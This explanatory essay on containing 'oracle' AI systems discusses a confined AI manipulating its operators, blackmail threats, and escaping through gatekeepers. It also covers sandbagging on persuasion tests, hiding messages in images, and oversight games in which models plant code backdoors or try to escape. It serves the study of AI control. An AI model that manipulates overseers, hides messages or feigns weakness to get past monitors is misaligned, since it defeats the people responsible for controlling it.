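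They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards. Their main reply is that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

That reply works well against a threat about the future, but less well against one about the past. The AI could claim that a design the operator took out last week contains a fault that only the AI can repair. The AI had no incentive to plant such a fault, but an operator who hasn't understood the theorem may not know that.

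The 2021 paper proposes two variants that reward correct answers more directly. In one, two AIs debate in front of the operator in the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the AI gets more reward when the operator makes better forecasts. The operator states a probability for some event, and the AI's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what happened. If the operator gives 90% to something that happens, the score is −0.11, compared with −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%. Misleading the operator would therefore reduce the AI's reward. Like the counterfactual oracle, this variant needs events whose outcomes somebody can later confirm, though the AI predicts those outcomes instead of waiting for them.

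### Making manipulation harder or pointless

Limiting an AI to a short list of answers restricts it regardless of its goals. The designers don't need to know whether the AI is honest, as long as they can tolerate every answer on the list. A reward scheme can allow long answers and open-ended questions, but only if the AI's real goal is the reward and the designers have removed every way to increase it through persuasion.

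| Design | What the AI gains by swaying a reader | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of answers | Whatever it wants from the options on the list | Cannot stop a harmful choice among permitted answers |
| Counterfactual oracle | Nothing, if it cares only about its reward | Needs outcomes that a machine can score |
| Sealed room | A higher reward before the door opens | Rewards convincing answers |

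If an AI cares only about the reward, greater skill at persuasion does not weaken the counterfactual oracle design, because the AI earns nothing by influencing its readers. No amount of training could give the chemist that protection. But designers can observe an answer's length far more easily than an AI's goal. Armstrong notes that it is much easier to teach an AI to behave safely by rewarding it than to write down a goal that would make it safe, but much harder to confirm what the AI has learned than to confirm that it follows a written goal.

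The hospital could combine the two strategies by asking the counterfactual oracle for twelve cure rates in whole per cent, about 80 bits in all, and accepting no explanation. An oracle that cares only about the reward has no motive to distort the figures. If it secretly has other goals, the answer is still too short to contain a plea about the link or a design with a hidden flaw. The oracle could, however, raise the figure for compound 7 by a few points, and a single trial might not show whether that was a lie or an ordinary mistake.

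## What happens as the ability gap grows

The hospital could combine several of these protections. Suppose the oracle tries to get a link to patient records. A screening system passes 10% of its manipulative answers, the chemist yields to 20% of those and asks the panel for the link, and the panel approves 5% of her requests. Each attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05), far less often than it would with any one of the three layers alone.

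A confined AI can try more than once, however. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). At four attempts per working day, the AI would make a thousand attempts in a year.

This assumes the hospital keeps using the oracle after every failure. If it permanently deleted the oracle the first time the screening system blocked a manipulative answer, the oracle's chance of ever getting the link would be about 0.11% (0.001/0.901). But somebody would have to recognise that the block was not a false alarm, and an oracle that understood the rule would wait for an attempt it expected to work.

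The layers give much less protection against an answer failure, because the panel has no say in whether the hospital tests compound 7. Only the screening system and the chemist can stop the oracle, so each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the oracle has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

### Why the layers weaken together

Greater skill at persuasion weakens every layer of the protocol, whereas a reactor engineer can usually assume that whatever wears out a pump won't also wear out the alarm. A more persuasive AI writes answers that look more innocent to the screening system and sound more convincing to the chemist, and it gives her better arguments to repeat to the panel. If its rate of getting past each of these three layers doubles, its overall chance of success rises eightfold.

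| | Screening system passes | Chemist yields | Panel approves | One attempt succeeds | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 693 |
| Each rate doubled | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.8% | 86 |
| Each rate doubled again | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6.4% | 10 |

The last column is a version of the control half-life from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance reaches one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) attempts.

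A fourth layer that stopped 90% of what reached it would reduce the hospital's starting risk to 0.01%. It would also weaken as the AI improved, so each doubling would multiply the risk by sixteen instead of eight.

The hospital could also get the starting figure wrong by testing each layer separately. Suppose a tenth of the oracle's manipulative answers are so subtle that the screening system passes them all, and these persuade the chemist 80% of the time. The system blocks the rest, which would have persuaded her about 13% of the time. In separate tests, the system would pass 10% of manipulative answers and the chemist would yield to about 20%, so the hospital would expect 2% to get past both. The true figure is 8%, because the chemist sees only the subtle answers. The hospital should therefore test her on answers that have already passed the screening.

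### The case for pessimism

Pessimists expect a large enough ability gap to push all these rates towards 100%, but nobody knows how large it would have to be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive than human experts. This showed that the limit of persuasiveness is above the level of the best persuaders they could recruit, but not how far above.

Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Cognitive uncontainability* why defenders can't work out the answer by thinking harder. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Similarly, to predict exactly which argument the oracle would choose, a hospital would have to be about as good at persuasion as the oracle.

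The hospital might not recognise a persuasive argument even if it saw one in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't know the physics that makes the design work. Similarly, a panel could read the oracle's next message, honestly report that it would never persuade anyone, and be wrong.

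Not every rule needs a complete list of the oracle's strategies. In Yudkowsky's own example, a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board. Similarly, a safety director who never reads the oracle's messages doesn't have to foresee them, but he still has to worry about what the chemist will say after reading them.

Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that limits on an AI's abilities could be useful early in development, but that we can't expect to keep a superintelligent AI confined "forever, or even for a short time". If he is right, a protocol can help only before the AI becomes superintelligent.

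Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reasons from the worst case, as cryptographers do. He argues that nobody could fully control an AI that keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent, and he thinks partial safety is not enough when the danger is extinction. Worst-case reasoning is a sensible way to decide what a complete solution would have to withstand, but the hospital can learn little from it about how much a protocol reduces the risk from a less capable oracle. Yampolskiy accepts that some kinds of control are probably possible in some situations.

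An AI can also wait for circumstances that favor it. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an online post, points out that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and argues that an AI could do the same. At the hospital, the opportunity might be an epidemic, or a month in which the chemist is about to lose her funding.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what the AI tells them, so the common picture of the persuader as a salesman is wrong. The danger is that people won't notice the one thing that is wrong, or won't care enough about the truth to pursue it. On this account, the chemist's 20% could rise just because the oracle had been right about the last forty compounds, even if its rhetoric had not improved.

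### The case that persuasion levels off

Optimists reply that extra intelligence stops helping in some activities. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, while the best chess players can beat almost everyone. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses than pessimists think, because listeners are unpredictable and push back when they feel manipulated. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds that evolution has probably been improving human persuasion for a long time, which it has not done for mathematics, so an AI may have less room to do better at persuasion.

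Some evidence suggests that persuasiveness levels off as models grow. Bocconi University describes a study in which larger models gained little persuasiveness once they could write a readable, relevant argument of about 200 words. When the researchers adjusted for this ability, the relationship between size and persuasiveness disappeared. But even a perfect persuader may achieve little in 200 words, and the study doesn't show what a model could do with two years of daily conversation.

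Some sceptics predict more narrowly that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That kind of persuasion matters more for gatekeepers than changing political opinions does. The AI raised more than the canvassers did in the donation experiment, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because people gave only pence.

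Persuasion could also plateau far above the level any one person has reached. Suppose there are ten styles of persuasion, each effective on an independent 10% of people. A human who has mastered one style persuades 10% of listeners. An AI that was no better at any style, but could use whichever suited the listener, would persuade about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

Another reason for optimism is that some people may refuse to release an AI no matter what it says. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky quotes a sceptic who said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. If 30% of people were like this, a randomly chosen panel of five would include at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If release required a unanimous vote, that person would block it even if the AI could persuade everybody else.

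A panel with a member who can't be persuaded would also turn down every deserving request, so in practice the hospital would have no release procedure.

The strongest argument for optimism is that a restricted channel limits what an AI can say, however persuasive it is. An oracle that can only name one of twelve compounds has twelve possible messages. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for domains narrow enough for people to search completely, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

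He adds that every game takes place in the real world, where a program might turn its transistors into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The hospital faces a more ordinary version of this problem, because it can list all twelve answers but not everything that might follow from acting on them. Compound 7 could be dangerous because of a fact only the oracle knows, just as the air conditioner worked because of facts nobody in the eleventh century knew. Although a short list protects people from argument at any ability gap, it protects them from a harmful choice only as far as they understand the items on it.

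### Scoring overseers like chess players

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the ability gap by having language models play against each other. In each game, one side is the "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and the other is the "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They scored the models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

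1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Each model has separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. The researchers measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again when further ability no longer helped.

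They checked this pattern with a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, and working backwards gives a perfect strategy for the whole game. The models' ratings rose with general ability and levelled off once the models found that strategy. Optimists expect persuasive ability to level off in the same way, but nobody knows whether persuasion has a perfect strategy.

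The researchers then moved on to four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard judges. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company spends five simulated months trying to gain trust and escape, while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

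| Game | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini's rises much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 400 points are the gap in general ability. The percentages are estimated success rates for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps, up to twenty, from the lines they fitted to the ratings. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each worked 80% of the time would work only 41% of the time. Debate has the highest rate, 51.7%, but that is close to no oversight at all, because a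 judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. In Debate, it settles at about 50%. In Mafia and Wargames, where a random player would almost never win, longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows because Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a moderate gap and one step is best for a larger gap, because Houdinis improve faster than the models checking them.

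### How far the games apply to people

The Guards were language models, so a newer model can replace an older one, but the hospital has no similar way to raise its chemist's rating by 400 points. When a Guard's rating rises with general ability, as in Debate, more capable models make better overseers. That doesn't directly help a person whose own ability stays the same. For human gatekeepers, the Houdini's rate of improvement matters more.

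By that measure, Debate and Wargames are more encouraging than their percentages suggest, because more capable Houdinis did hardly any better in them. The 9.4% in Wargames probably has more to do with rules that favour the AI trying to escape than with the gap. More capable Houdinis did do better in Backdoor Code, but only because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. The Guards noticed working flaws about as often as they did with less capable Houdinis.

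There are good reasons not to rely on the flat lines. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries but did not train them to. The Houdinis in Wargames used roughly similar strategies whatever their ability, which may be why the more capable ones didn't win more often. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones are far more capable.

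The narrator in Wargames kept inventing a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate, and she turned up in 12% of the transcripts. Invented characters like her are the only human gatekeepers in any of the games, and they do whatever the narrator decides. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages from the games to estimate how often its own gatekeepers would give in. The method of fitting a line to each side's results is more useful than the numbers.

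### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could apply that method to people by keeping the listeners the same and changing the AI. They could repeat the volunteer experiment proposed for panels, using successive generations of models, and plot each model's success rate against its general ability. If the line flattened over several generations, even in conversations lasting hours, that would support the optimists. The volunteers should be hard to persuade, because a success rate already at 95% can't rise much.

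Repeated tests of the same volunteers would show whether some people refuse whatever they hear. If everyone had an independent 50% chance of refusing in each test, only about 1 in 1,000 would refuse ten times in a row. If 300 in 1,000 did so against ten different persuaders, a hospital could look for such people and put them on its panel. Researchers could also repeat the tests with shorter and shorter answers to measure how much protection each limit adds.

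Results like these could show which side is right only over the range of abilities tested. A line that kept rising would quickly undermine the optimists' case, but a flat one could start to rise again with a new kind of model. The AI might also hold back during testing. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expect that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. If the test is meant to show that the AI is not dangerously persuasive, it could pass by deliberately failing to persuade anyone.

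For now, researchers have to rely on judgement. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about which persuasion risks were worst, largely because they disagreed about how well AI persuasion works.

### Stricter rules for more capable systems

Babcock and colleagues propose restrictions that increase with an AI's intelligence. Above some level, nobody should have a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI. Above a higher level, people should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. A laboratory that doesn't know where these levels lie can still tighten its rules as its systems improve.

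Under the first restriction, the chemist could still submit a question and read one answer, but the oracle couldn't find out which part she doubted and write a better version. The second restriction is there because an AI may influence records that nobody thinks of as messages. A capable enough oracle might choose its actions for the impression they make on an engineer who reads its activity log. Babcock and colleagues also warn that an AI asked to produce images could hide messages in them, or use the images to attack the software that displays them.

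They don't say where either level lies, and finding out may be dangerous. They note that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves. They therefore want the container to stay secure even if the AI turns out to be significantly more intelligent than expected.

The layered calculation shows how much a wrong guess about the oracle's ability could matter. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that its oracle belongs in the first row of the table, where 0.1% of attempts succeed, and a 10% chance that it belongs in the third, where 6.4% succeed. The average risk per attempt is then 0.73%, and almost nine tenths of that comes from the chance that the oracle belongs in the third row. The hospital should therefore choose its rules for the most capable oracle it might plausibly have.

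Babcock and colleagues call a containment measure "light" if it is about as burdensome as using a software library, and "heavy" if it severely reduces the AI's performance or usefulness. They count restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers as heavy. This restriction would work against an AI that tries to talk its way out, but it would also make the AI much harder to study. A laboratory that moved to the strictest level too early would learn little about the system it was testing.

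### Whether containment is impossible in principle

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer a mathematical argument that no rules can be strict enough. It relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The argument then works as follows:

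1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict would tell us whether T stops.
4. No procedure can tell us that for every T, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI can run any program whatsoever, and conclude that no control strategy can contain it.

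The proof rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to contain. Alfonseca and colleagues also use a strict definition of containment, in which the control strategy must stop the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act at all other times. A hospital could accept a weaker standard, with a checker that answers "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and block everything except "safe". This would block some harmless answers, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

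Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think such proofs don't help here because a superintelligent AI would be unrestricted and would take the state of the world as its input. But the hospital can avoid having to prove anything about the oracle's reasoning by putting a small program at the exit that passes on a number from 1 to 12 and discards everything else. Engineers can verify that program completely, whatever the oracle computes. They can't verify that nothing bad will happen after the chemist reads "7", but that is because the outcome depends on drugs and factories, not because of the halting problem.

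One of the paper's examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 programs of one small size, known as five-state machines, still had no proof that they would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

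Alfonseca and colleagues make a more modest point that is easier to defend. People run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and experience gives them good reason to be confident. It isn't obvious that anyone could have the same confidence in a superintelligent AI. That is a reason for caution, but the mathematics doesn't establish whether a given protocol would work.

### Buying time

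Most people who write about confinement, including the pessimists, see it as temporary. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such methods are "at best temporary safety measures". The argument for using them anyway is that a protocol that works for a year at the present ability gap gives researchers a year to study the system, learn what it does when it thinks nobody can stop it, and work on a successor that would be safe without guards.

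Critics object that confining an AI is useless without a plan for using its answers. A laboratory that confines its own AI does nothing about the next laboratory, which may not confine its AI. Some people in online discussions of oracles ask whether a group that had the world's only oracle for six months could use it to make everyone permanently safer. If the group can't say how, the protocol only postpones the problem.

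This objection is weak against the hospital, which wants an antibiotic and can stop when it has one, but much stronger against a company that says it is confining a powerful AI for the sake of humanity.

*An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes that people make the long-term plan themselves and divide it into steps. They would ask the oracle only specific technical questions whose answers they can test quickly and reversibly, and they would reward it after the answer has worked. For example, they might ask for a simple program that predicts share prices over short periods. If the program makes money within days, they know the answer was good.

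The division of labour is sensible because it keeps the oracle away from decisions where manipulation would do the most damage. The sample plan is much weaker. The operators earn $100 billion, build an intelligence agency larger than America's, use the oracle's hacking tools to find everyone who is developing advanced AI, and make them stop. The post calls the plan lame and doesn't explain the last step, which matters most. The plan also requires the public to trust a small group with a great deal of secret power.

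The proposal acknowledges a worst case for confinement, in which the oracle would rather another AI ruled the world than its operators did. All its answers will then be manipulative, and the operators can expect nothing good from them. One commenter thought an oracle that cares only about its current reward would be most useful for speeding up research on AI safety. It might well help, but many answers about how to make an AI safe are as hard to check as the factory's software.

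A plan also limits the number of questions, as Turchin's rationing would. That advantage disappears if many groups do the same. If ten organisations each confine an AI and ask it a hundred questions, and each question carries a 0.1% risk of escape, the chance that at least one AI escapes is 63%, the same as for one organisation that asks a thousand.
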